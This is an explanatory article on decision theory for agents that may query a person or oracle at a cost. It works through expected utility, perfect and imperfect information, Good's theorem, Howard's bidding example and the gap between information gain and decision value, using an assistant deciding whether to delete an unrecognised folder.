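# When an agent should ask for help: the value of information and the cost of a query

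## What does it mean for an agent to ask for help at a cost?

An agent that must act without knowing everything that matters can often consult a person, an expert system or a sensor first, but doing so costs money, time or somebody's attention. Decision theorists define the *value of information* as how much the agent can expect the answer to improve its decision. The basic rule is to ask when this value exceeds the cost of asking. Engineers have used the idea to schedule inspections and measurements, and computer scientists now apply it to robots and software that work for people. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the ambition of building machines that take advice to the "Advice Taker", a program that John McCarthy described in 1959 and that was supposed to learn by being told.

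### Choosing under uncertainty

An *agent* is anything that chooses among *actions*, whether a person, a robot or a program. The *state* is whatever lies outside the agent's control and affects how an action turns out. Suppose an assistant program is clearing space on a shared disk and finds a folder it does not recognise. It can delete the folder or leave it. The two possible states are that somebody still wants the folder and that nobody does. The assistant puts the chance that somebody wants it at 0.05.

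| | Nobody wants it (0.95) | Somebody wants it (0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | +10 | −100 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 |

The entries in the table are *utilities*, numbers that measure how good each outcome is. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Deleting the folder has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0. With only these two options, the assistant should delete, even though about one deletion in twenty will destroy something a person wanted.

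The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an umbrella and a 0.6 chance of rain. Suppose that walking dry but encumbered is worth 5, getting wet 0, and walking dry and unencumbered 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 4. If the three utilities change to 4, 2 and 8, their order stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which action is best. The cost of asking must be measured on the same scale as the other utilities. If someone restates the folder's payoffs in units a third as large, so that 10 becomes 30 and −100 becomes −300, the cost of asking must triple too.

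The probabilities come from the agent's *belief*, its distribution of confidence over the possible states. The agent updates its belief on new evidence using *Bayes' rule*. In the simplest case, the evidence rules out some states, and the agent sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayesian Epistemology*). When the evidence is less decisive, as it usually is, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of seeing that evidence in that state, then rescales the results.

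Suppose the assistant notices that somebody opened the folder last week, and that this happens with 60% of wanted folders and 5% of unwanted ones. The product for "wanted" is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03, and for "unwanted" it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. After rescaling, the chance that somebody wants the folder has gone from 0.05 to about 0.39. An answer from a person works on a belief in just the same way. (In what follows the assistant has seen no such sign, and its belief stays at 0.05.)

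### Choosing again and again

Most agents make a series of decisions, and the standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there. For example, a robot is in an MDP if it always knows which hallway intersection it has reached and picks a direction at each one, even though its wheels sometimes overshoot.

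A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the process has no fixed end, modellers usually multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. This keeps the total finite and is equivalent to assuming that the process ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

In a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state and gets only clues to it. The hallway robot is in a POMDP if its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction, so that it has to infer where it probably is. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model from operations research into artificial intelligence, and it gives a small example of how a robot's belief about its position changes. Four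 squares lie in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts on one of those three, each equally likely. Its moves succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise go the opposite way. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started on the second square, it would probably have reached the goal, so its belief shifts to 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. When it moves east again and still does not see the goal, the probability that it is on the fourth square rises to 0.736.

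The belief contains everything in the robot's history that is relevant to where it is now, so the robot can discard the history and choose its actions from the belief alone. This turns a POMDP into an MDP with infinitely many states, one for each possible belief.

In this model, asking a question can be treated like any other action. Kaelbling and colleagues do not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because nearly every action does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask the way arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. It is still convenient to define a *query* as an action that puts a question to someone and leaves the rest of the world unchanged. How well this definition fits depends on the setting. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) added an explicit "ask" action to two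 standard test problems. In one, a robot collects rock samples, and nothing else changes while it asks. In the other, the robot chases a target that keeps moving while it asks.

### What an oracle can tell

The *oracle* is the person or device that answers the agent's questions. It can be wrong, since it may be a tired colleague or a cheap microphone. Researchers have sorted human help in many ways, and Najar and Chetouani complain that the terms overlap badly. For example, "feedback" can mean a verdict on what the agent just did or a correction telling it what it should have done. To decide whether help is worth the cost of a query, it is useful to sort help by what the answer is about.

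The question may be about the state of the world. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the right door and loses 100 for opening the wrong one, the same stakes as in the folder example. It may listen first, at a cost of 1, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. Reisinger and Tam (2022), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, study a stricter arrangement. The agent sees the state only when it incurs an observation cost, and between observations it must repeat its last action, as a doctor might keep a patient on the same drug until the next test. Questions about the state are the classical case, and the theory of what an answer is worth, which question to prefer, and how to space questions over time developed around them.

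An answer may instead tell the agent the reward of an action, which is the kind of answer at issue when a learning agent decides whether to pay for feedback. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that earns a reward at every step but must pay to find out how much. Its example is a clinical trial, where the reward is the patient's outcome and measuring it requires an expensive test. An agent that never pays will never learn which of its actions are good. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (Cohn, Maxim and colleagues) lets an agent ask its human operator how rewarding a state is, or how likely an action is to lead to each possible next state. These answers describe the rules of the agent's world, and they stay useful long after the current step.

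A *mentor* is an oracle that shows the action it would take in the current situation. An agent with a mentor can learn that an action is a bad idea without trying it, so whether asking can protect an agent from irreparable mistakes depends largely on mentors. Asmar and Kochenderfer consider a similar oracle, which suggests an action. The agent treats the suggestion as evidence about the hidden state and remains free to do something else. The better the adviser, the stronger the evidence. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3. An adviser of the lowest quality in their model suggests each with probability one third, so its suggestions carry no information. A somewhat better one suggests them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The agent does not know the adviser's quality in advance and must also infer it from experience.

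Finally, the agent may need to know what a person wants. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) considers software agents that each handle a purchase for the same manager, who has left something unsaid, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The answer may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. Theorists model the general situation as an *assistance game*, in which a machine and a person share a goal that only the person knows. Most questions that language-model agents ask their users are of this sort, and they are unusual in that the person who answers is also the one who is interrupted and who lives with the result.

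These kinds of answer overlap. The assistant could ask whether anybody uses the folder, how bad losing it would be, whether the owner would delete it, or what the owner wants to keep in general, and any of the four replies might be enough to decide what to do. They can also be modeled the same way, with every unknown treated as a hidden part of the state, as Asmar and Kochenderfer do with the adviser's reliability. But the replies differ in how many decisions they cover. "Yes, delete it" covers one folder, while "I never need anything from before 2020" may cover hundreds, though the owner may have overlooked an exception that a question about the particular folder would have brought to mind.

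### A price or a limit

There are two common ways to model the cost of asking. The simpler is a *price per query*, c, which the agent subtracts from its utility each time it asks. Krueger and colleagues score their agent by total reward minus c times the number of queries, and Reisinger and Tam subtract a fixed cost for each look at the state. A price makes it easy to compare the cost of asking with the benefit, if somebody can estimate what a minute of the owner's attention is worth in disk space and lost files. That estimate is often the least reliable number in the calculation.

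The alternative is a *limit*, which may cap the total number of queries or how fast the oracle can answer them. In some of the earliest work on costly observation, which Reisinger and Tam cite, the controller had a fixed number of measurements to spread over a fixed period. With a cap on the total, the agent needs to keep count. Asmar and Kochenderfer add a counter to the observable part of the state. Each query lowers it by one, and at zero the "ask" action is no longer available. An agent that ignores the counter does badly. For example, a baseline in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) queries at every step, learns fast, and exhausts its budget at once.

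When each question has a fixed cost, the agent can always ask another, and the thousandth costs as much as the first. A pure limit instead lets the agent ask a set number of questions at no direct cost, and then no more. Each question still has an indirect cost under the limit, because it leaves the agent with one fewer to ask later.

A modeller can use both. Asmar and Kochenderfer propose a direct cost alongside their counter. Wang and colleagues charge one fee for the interruption when an agent submits a question, and another for the time the answer takes when the manager answers it. If the agent finds the missing detail itself before the manager answers, it withdraws the question and owes only the first fee. They also impose a rate limit. In each period the manager is available only with some probability, and then answers at most one question, however many agents are waiting. Their agents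 also incur a cost for every period a task stays unfinished, so a slow answer is costly even when the fees are zero.

In the folder example, a single number, c, is enough to represent the cost of asking. Besides deleting the folder or leaving it, the assistant can now ask the owner and decide after the reply. Nineteen times in twenty, the owner will not want the folder, and the assistant will incur c and delete it anyway. One time in twenty, asking will prevent a loss of 100. Deleting without asking is already worth 4.5, so asking is better only if it is worth more than that after subtracting c.

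## How much is one answer worth before a single decision?

Suppose the owner always knows whether anybody wants the folder and answers truthfully. If the assistant asks, it can expect 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 before subtracting any loss from asking, compared with 4.5 for deleting without asking. The answer is therefore worth 5, and the assistant should ask whenever the loss from asking is less than that.

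### Perfect and imperfect answers

The same calculation works for any single decision. Write b(s) for the agent's probability of state s, and U(a, s) for the utility of action a in that state. An agent that acts at once works out the average utility of each action and takes the best:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(a, s)

An agent that will learn the state before acting can take the best action in each state. To find out what that is worth in advance, it averages over the states afterwards. The difference between the two is the *expected value of perfect information*, or EVPI:

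EVPI = Σₛ b(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − V₀

Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) gives a quicker way to calculate the same number. An action's opportunity loss in a given state is how much worse it does than the best action for that state. The EVPI is the average opportunity loss of the action the agent would choose now, which here is deleting the folder. If nobody wants the folder, deleting is the best action, so the loss is 0. If somebody does want it, deleting gives −100 and leaving it gives 0, so the loss is 100. The chance that somebody wants it is 0.05, so the EVPI is 0.05 × 100 = 5.

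Most oracles make mistakes. Let P(o|s) be the probability of hearing answer o when the state is s, and let b(s|o) be the agent's belief after it has applied Bayes' rule to that answer. The *expected value of sample information*, or EVSI, is

EVSI = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σₛ b(s|o) U(a, s) − V₀

The word "sample" comes from statistics, where the answer is usually a batch of measurements. *Value of information* (VoI) covers both quantities, because a perfect answer is the case in which o reveals s.

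Suppose that the owner has a poor memory and is right 90% of the time, whichever the true state is.

| Owner's reply | Chance of this reply | Chance that somebody wants the folder, given the reply | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody wants it" | 0.86 | 0.006 | Delete | 9.36 |
| "Somebody wants it" | 0.14 | 0.32 | Leave | 0 |

Asking this owner has an expected utility of 0.86 × 9.36 = 8.05, so the EVSI is 8.05 − 4.5 = 3.55.

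Subtracting the cost of the question from the expected value of the answer gives the *net value of the query*, which Raiffa and Schlaifer call the expected net gain of sampling. If a question costs 4, the assistant gains 1 on average by asking the owner with the perfect memory and loses 0.45 by asking the forgetful one, so it should ask only the first.

No answer about the state can be worth more than EVPI, which is usually much easier to compute than EVSI. If the query cost exceeds EVPI, the agent can decide not to ask without working out how reliable the oracle is. Raiffa and Schlaifer extend the bound to further questions. After the forgetful owner's reply, the assistant still has an expected opportunity loss of 5 − 3.55 = 1.45, so asking another oracle after every such reply cannot add more than 1.45, however good that oracle is.

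Subtracting c from the VoI requires that both be in the same unit and that a unit be worth the same to the agent however many it already has. Raiffa and Schlaifer argue that the second condition holds more often than one might think, and that the unit need not be money. For example, a clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug may care mainly about how many patients recover. The cost of further testing can then be the number of patients who fare worse because they were in the trial.

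The assumption is less safe when the stakes are large compared with what the agent owns. An answer's worth can then be measured by the most the agent would pay for it or by how much it raises expected utility. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, these two measures are guaranteed to rank sources of information in the same order only if the agent's utility for money is linear or exponential. The folder's payoffs are already utilities, so this problem does not arise there.

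### Why a free answer cannot lower expected utility

In the folder example, both answers had a positive value before subtracting the cost of the query. More generally, an agent that meets a few conditions can never expect to do worse by hearing a free answer before it acts. Philosophers usually call this Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good.

The proof takes a few lines. For each action a and answer o, define

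g(a, o) = Σₛ b(s) P(o|s) U(a, s)

The quantity g(a, o) is the part of the expected utility of a that comes from cases where the agent would hear o. Summing it over all answers gives the ordinary expected utility of a, because the probabilities of the answers sum to 1 in every state. An agent that acts now must pick one action for all answers, so it gets maxₐ Σₒ g(a, o). An agent that listens first can pick a different action for each answer, so it gets Σₒ maxₐ g(a, o).

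Now let a* be the action the agent would take without asking. Whatever the answer, the best action after hearing it is at least as good as a*, so maxₐ g(a, o) ≥ g(a*, o). Summing both sides over the answers gives

Σₒ maxₐ g(a, o) ≥ Σₒ g(a*, o) = maxₐ Σₒ g(a, o)

which is the theorem. The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the average. Put less formally, an agent that has heard an answer can still do what it was going to do anyway, so the answer only adds options.

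The proof also shows that an answer is worth nothing if a* is still a best action after every answer the agent might hear, because the two sides are then equal. If there is any chance of an answer that would make another action better than a*, the value is positive. An answer can therefore change the agent's belief a great deal and still be worthless, because the agent would have acted the same way whatever it heard.

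Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* also explains the theorem with a picture. The horizontal axis is the probability p that somebody wants the folder, and the vertical axis is expected utility. Deleting gives a line that falls from 10 at p = 0 to −100 at p = 1, and leaving gives a flat line at 0. The assistant takes whichever is higher, so its value follows the falling line down to zero and then runs flat. This curve can only bend upward, because it is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. An answer moves the assistant to one of two points on the curve, one on each side of where it started. The changes in p cancel out on average, so the assistant's expected utility after asking lies on the straight line between the two points. That line is never below the curve, and the gap between the line and the curve at the starting belief is the value of the answer.

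For a perfect answer, the two points are the ends of the curve, at heights 10 and 0. At p = 0.05, the line between them is at height 9.5 and the curve is at 4.5. The forgetful owner's replies move p only to 0.006 or 0.32, so the line is shorter and passes lower, at 8.05.

The theorem holds on average, so a particular answer can still leave the agent worse off. The forgetful owner's reply changes the assistant's action only when it is "somebody wants it", which happens 14% of the time. In 9.5% of all cases the owner is mistaken, and the assistant forgoes a gain of 10. In the other 4.5% the owner is right, and the assistant avoids a loss of 100. So when the reply changes the action, it makes things worse about two times in three. Asking is still worth 0.045 × 100 − 0.095 × 10 = 3.55 on average, because the avoided loss is ten times the forgone gain.

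Even a true answer can lead to a worse choice. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) describes somebody who thinks it equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so without any information it is better to stay in. They then correctly learn that it is not raining, which raises the expected utility of going out to 10, so they go out. But it is windy, and they get 6 instead of 8. Finding out whether it was raining was still a good idea, because it raised the expected utility from 8 to about 9.3.

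### What the proof assumes

Skyrms sets out the conditions. The agent must judge actions by their expected utility, and the states of the world must not depend on which action it picks. The agent must also be sure that it will update on the answer by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser who updates correctly but then always picks the worst option, and so has no reason to want information.

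Asking must also leave everything else unchanged. Skyrms takes an example of a query that violates this condition from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry, and Abbott keeps asking whether it still is. Costello lights the match to check, which shows that it was dry but leaves him without a usable match when he needs one.

An oracle can make mistakes without violating any of these conditions. The assistant learns for certain only that the owner gave a particular reply, and it weighs that reply by how often such replies are right. It needs a realistic estimate of how often that is, because the theorem concerns what the agent itself expects. An assistant that overrates the owner's memory will overrate the answer too, and may delete things it should have kept. If one of the conditions fails, even a free answer can do harm.

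### Who found the theorem

Good published the proof in 1967 in reply to a puzzle about probability. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked ten years earlier why anybody should prefer a probability based on more evidence. For example, the probability that a horse called Eclipse will win has one value given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything known about the race. If a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, both values are correct. Good replied that a bettor who uses more of the evidence can expect to win more.

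Others had made the argument before him. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw, gave much the same one in 1931 for a series of bets. Torsell illustrates it with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%, and the average over the bag is 50%. Somebody who bets 1 at even odds on each toss, without seeing the coin, can expect to break even. A bettor who sees the color first can bet on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones. Two coins in five must be red for the average to be 50%, so the expected gain is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 per toss. Hosiasson showed that the extra description, here the coin's color, never reduces the total expected gain, and increases it if it changes any of the bets.

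Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had reached the result in the 1920s but never published it. His two pages of notes appeared as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). They contain the same picture of a curve with a straight line above it, and they already cover imperfect answers. Ramsey's agent learns whether some proposition K is true, and K only changes the probability of the proposition the agent cares about. The gain is positive unless K is irrelevant. Ramsey's curve bends everywhere because his agent can adjust its action by small amounts, so every relevant answer changes what it does at least slightly. The assistant has only two actions, so a relevant answer can be worth nothing because it may not change which one the assistant chooses.

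Pettigrew considers the definition a bigger contribution than the theorem, and credits Hosiasson with publishing the definition first. Valuing an answer by the decisions it would lead to requires thinking of beliefs as guides to action, and the inequality is easy to prove after that.

### Doubt and stakes

The value of an answer depends heavily on what the agent believes before asking. The table shows how the folder example changes as the chance that somebody wants the folder rises from 0 to 1.

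| Chance that somebody wants it | Best action without asking | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delete | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | Delete | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Delete | 5 | 3.55 |
| 0.091 (1/11) | Either | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| 0.20 | Leave | 8 | 5.2 |
| 0.50 | Leave | 5 | 0 |
| 0.90 | Leave | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Leave | 0 | 0 |

When p is 0 or 1, the assistant already knows the answer and gains nothing by asking. The value of asking peaks at p = 1/11, where deleting the folder and leaving it are equally good. Below 1/11, the assistant would delete the folder without asking, so a perfect answer is worth 100p, the chance of a disaster times its size. Above 1/11, it would leave the folder, so the answer is worth 10(1 − p), the chance that deleting is safe times the gain from deleting.

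*The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, a source of information raises expected utility most when the decision maker is indifferent between the options, and less the more strongly they prefer one. So an agent that strongly prefers one option has little to gain from asking for advice, even if it is very unsure about the facts. In this example, the assistant is most unsure about the folder at p = 0.5, where entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is highest. But a perfect answer is worth little more than half as much there as at p = 1/11, where the assistant is indifferent.

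The forgetful owner's answer is worth zero over more than half of the range. If the chance that somebody wants the folder is below 1/91, or about 1.1%, the assistant deletes it even when the owner says that somebody wants it, because the owner is more likely to be mistaken. If the chance is above 9/19, or about 47%, the assistant leaves the folder even when the owner says that nobody wants it. At p = 0.5, for example, that reply lowers the chance to 0.10, which is still slightly above 0.091, the threshold below which deleting is worthwhile.

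With a query cost of 4, the assistant should ask an owner with a perfect memory when the chance is between 4% and 60%. A change from 3% to 5% is enough to reverse the advice, and few people could defend an estimate that precise. Raiffa and Schlaifer make the general point that people who start with quite different beliefs often choose the same action after seeing a large sample, but whether to take a sample at all depends critically on those initial beliefs. They insist that the decision maker has to face up to that judgment, even when they would like more evidence for it.

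The value of an answer depends on the stakes as well as the doubt. Suppose a partial backup means that deleting a wanted folder loses 20 instead of 100, while the chance that somebody wants it is still 0.05. Deleting without asking is now worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5. A perfect answer raises this to 9.5, so its value has dropped from 5 to 1. The forgetful owner's answer is now worth nothing, because the assistant would delete the folder whatever the owner said. "Somebody wants it" still raises the chance to 0.32, but with the smaller loss the assistant should delete whenever the chance is below a third.

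The value of a perfect answer stops rising at 9.5, when the penalty for losing the folder reaches 190 and the assistant is indifferent between deleting it and leaving it alone. The answer is still worth 9.5 if the penalty is 1,000 or a million, because the assistant would leave the folder alone without asking, and asking only adds the chance to free some disk space safely. This limit depends on having a harmless option to fall back on. If leaving the folder could also cause a disaster, such as a full disk crashing a server, the value of the answer would keep rising as both losses grew.

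The EVSI also depends on how often the owner's answer is right. With the original payoffs and a chance of 0.05, the EVSI is zero if the owner is right only half the time. It stays zero until the owner is right about 65.5% of the time, because up to that point the assistant would delete the folder whatever the reply. Beyond that, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.145 to the EVSI. At a query cost of 4, the owner must be right at least 93.1% of the time to be worth asking.

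A slightly informative answer may be worth nothing while a much better one is worth a lot. This is the reverse of the diminishing returns that economists expect from most goods. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the observation to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984 and shows that it depends on how one measures the amount of information. Returns always diminish under one natural measure and almost never under another. For an agent choosing whom to ask, two cheap and unreliable advisers may be a poor substitute for one good one.

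### Howard's clairvoyant

We have considered one unknown so far, but most decisions have several, and the agent has to work out which is worth asking about. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis, gave the classic example in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984).

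A company is bidding for a contract, which goes to the lowest bidder. It does not know what the work will cost, and thinks any figure between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It also does not know its rivals' lowest bid, which it thinks is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, independent of the cost. If the company bids b, it wins with probability 1 − b/2 and then makes b − 1/2 on average. Its expected profit is the product of these, which is greatest at b = 5/4, where the company wins three times in eight and expects to make 27/96, or about 0.28.

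Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both of the unknowns for a fee.

| What the company learns | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | |
| Its own cost | 1 plus half the cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | Just under it, if it is above 1/2; otherwise no bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under the rival bid, if that is above the cost; otherwise no bid | 56/96 | 29/96 |

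Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much to the company as knowing its own cost, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide. Howard's explanation is that a company that knows the rival's bid can choose whether to win the contract, and never has to bid lower than necessary. Knowing its own cost only lets it adjust its bid a little, and it still can't be sure of winning.

The value of a clairvoyant's answer is the most the company should pay anyone for information on the same question. For example, an accountants' estimate of the cost of the work is worth at most 1/96, the value of a perfect estimate. Howard compares the clairvoyant to the ideal engine in thermodynamics, which no one can build but which sets a standard for real engines.

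The rival's bid and the company's own cost are worth 29/96 if the company learns them together, but only 28/96 if it values each one alone and adds the results. A company that knows only the rival's bid will sometimes undercut it and then find that the work costs more than the contract pays. It will also pass up some cheap jobs because the rival's bid was below 1/2. Knowing its own cost prevents both mistakes, so that information is worth 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival's bid, twice what it is worth alone. If the clairvoyant charged 1.5/96 to reveal the cost and 27/96 to reveal the bid, a company that considered each offer separately would refuse to pay for the cost, even though the two together are worth 0.5/96 more than their combined price.

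## Is the most informative question the most valuable one?

To value the clairvoyant's answers, Howard had to work out the company's best bid for every answer it might get. Many systems that choose questions skip this step. They select the question that is expected to reduce their uncertainty most, and deal with the decision afterwards. This is often a reasonable shortcut, but it can select a question whose answer is worth nothing.

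### Counting bits

The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in the theory of communication. The entropy of a belief b is

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log b(s)

Logarithms to base 2 give entropy in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). A belief split evenly between two states has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain belief has an entropy of 0. The assistant's belief about the folder, 0.05 against 0.95, has an entropy of 0.29 bits.

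The *expected information gain* of a question is the amount by which the agent expects the answer to lower its entropy:

IG = H(b) − Σₒ P(o) H(b(·|o))

Here b(·|o) is the belief after answer o. This quantity is also called the mutual information between the state and the answer. An owner with a perfect memory removes all 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the folder, while the forgetful owner provides 0.12 bits.

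Lindley proposed this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Much of its appeal is that it requires no utilities. *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979) points out that a scientist designing an experiment usually has no clear utility function to maximise.

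Information gain is also easier to compute. Finding the best action after even one possible answer may be a hard planning problem, whereas information gain can be computed from the agent's beliefs alone. If the state determines the answer, the gain equals the answer's entropy, so the most informative yes-or-no question is the one that splits the probability most evenly. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) tests language models on a game in which they must identify a hidden item by asking about its attributes. With 25 equally likely items, the entropy is about 4.6 bits, so even the best questioner needs at least 4.6 yes-or-no questions on average. Information gain suits this game because the only aim is to identify the item.

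### What the bits leave out

In a paper reprinted by Howard and Matheson, Howard objected to using Shannon's measure of information for decisions. By that measure, if losing all your money in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper are equally probable, learning that either has happened provides the same amount of information. Howard argued that no theory built on probabilities alone can describe how much an uncertainty matters to a decision maker. In the bidding example, learning the company's own cost to the nearest hundredth provides about 6.6 bits and learning the rival's bid to the same precision provides 7.6, but learning the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much.

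The folder is a starker example. Suppose two colleagues are equally likely to have made it, and which of them did has no bearing on whether anyone wants it.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Which colleague made the folder? | 1 | 0 |
| Does anybody want it? (perfect memory) | 0.29 | 5 |
| Does anybody want it? (right 90% of the time) | 0.12 | 3.55 |

An assistant that ranks questions by information gain will ask who made the folder, and then delete it whatever the reply.

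Counting only information that matters to the decision eliminates the question about the colleagues, but other mistakes remain. Suppose the assistant must also choose between two times for the nightly backup. One is better by 0.1, and the assistant has no idea which. The answer provides a full bit about the best action but is worth only 0.05, a hundredth of what the perfect answer about the folder is worth. If the two times were closer in value, the answer would be worth even less but would still provide a full bit. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that an agent that maximises information gain may obtain an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value available.

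Relevant information about a serious matter can also be worthless if there is too little of it. When the chance that somebody wants the folder is 0.5, the forgetful owner's answer provides 0.53 bits, over four times as much as when the chance is 0.05. But its value falls from 3.55 to 0, because the assistant would leave the folder alone after either reply. This zero assumes that the assistant can ask only one person. If it could also ask somebody else who was equally reliable and made independent mistakes, two replies of "nobody wants it" would justify deleting the folder, and the pair of answers would be worth 3.55. Information gain measures the first answer's partial progress towards that decision, even though the answer has no value on its own.

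Some valuable answers increase uncertainty. At the original chance of 0.05, the forgetful owner's reply "somebody wants it" raises the entropy from 0.29 bits to 0.91. It is the only reply that changes what the assistant does, so the question's entire value of 3.55 comes from it. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that nobody should regret such an observation or throw it away, because it reveals that the earlier confidence was misplaced. DeGroot measures an answer's value by how much better the new best action is than the old one, with both judged under the new belief. This difference is never negative, and for "somebody wants it" it is 25.4.

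How much this matters depends on the problem. *NeuronSifter* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing measurements before selecting a treatment for simulated Alzheimer's disease. With the same budget, choosing by information gain gave an average loss of 0.193, while the paper's own system, which chooses measurements by their effect on the treatment decision, gave 0.160. A more conventional planner with the same objective as that system reached 0.166, so most of the difference comes from the objective. Choosing measurements at random gave 0.240, so information gain still achieved more than half of the new system's improvement over random choice. The best information-based method tested, which learns a policy for a whole series of measurements, reached 0.179.

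### Little information means little value

Information gain does put an upper bound on the value of an answer. Suppose all utilities lie within a range R, and let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under belief b. Tuisov proves the bound in three steps.

The *total variation distance* between two beliefs is the most by which they differ in the probability of any set of states. If an answer moves the belief by a distance TV, the expected utility of any action can rise by at most R × TV, which would happen if all the probability that moved went from the worst outcome to the best. The best action after the answer is therefore worth at most V(b) + R × TV. Averaging over the answers gives

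VoI ≤ R Σₒ P(o) TV(o)

*Pinsker's inequality* then relates this distance to information. It states that TV(o) ≤ √(D(o)/2), where D(o) = Σₛ b(s|o) ln[b(s|o)/b(s)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the answer has moved the belief. The average of D(o) over the answers is exactly the information gain in nats. Finally, by *Jensen's inequality*, the average of some square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so

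VoI ≤ R √(IG/2)

The value of advice can come very close to the limit. Suppose someone wins 1 for correctly guessing a fair coin toss and 0 otherwise, and a helper who has glimpsed the coin is right 60% of the time. The helper's advice raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, so it is worth 0.1. It provides 0.020 nats of information, for which the formula gives a limit of 0.1003.

The limit is loose for the folder. The utilities run from −100 to 10, so R is 110, and the formula limits the value of a perfect answer to about 35, while the true value is 5. If a query costs 4, the formula rules out asking an owner who is right less than about 58% of the time, whereas the exact calculation rules out anyone below 93.1%. An agent can use the formula to discard some questions with little computation, but the questions that remain may still be worthless. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*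 (2014) describes a tighter limit, which the physicist Ruslan Stratonovich defined as the highest expected utility that any source could make possible with a given amount of information.

### When the two measures agree

Information gain equals the value of information when the agent must announce a probability for every state and its utility is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Weather forecasters are sometimes scored this way. The agent does best by announcing its actual belief, and its expected score is then Σₛ b(s) log b(s), which is −H(b). The expected improvement from an answer is therefore the expected fall in entropy.

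Entropy therefore reflects the utilities of a forecaster with a logarithmic score. DeGroot shows that other measures of uncertainty also reflect particular utilities. Variance reflects those of an agent that must estimate a number and loses the square of its error. The probability of the most likely state, which people usually call confidence, reflects those of an agent that gets 1 for naming the true state and 0 for naming any other. Under mild mathematical conditions, any measure of uncertainty corresponds to some decision problem if getting an answer never increases it on average. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that statisticians have never agreed on what qualifies as a valid measure of information, which is less surprising if each measure suits a different decision.

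DeGroot also corrects a claim that only the entropy measure is additive. A measure is additive if the expected gain from two answers equals the gain from one plus the further gain from the other. The value of information is also additive, so Howard's 27/96 for learning the rival's bid and the further 2/96 for learning the cost add up to the value of learning both.

### Exchange rates and confidence thresholds

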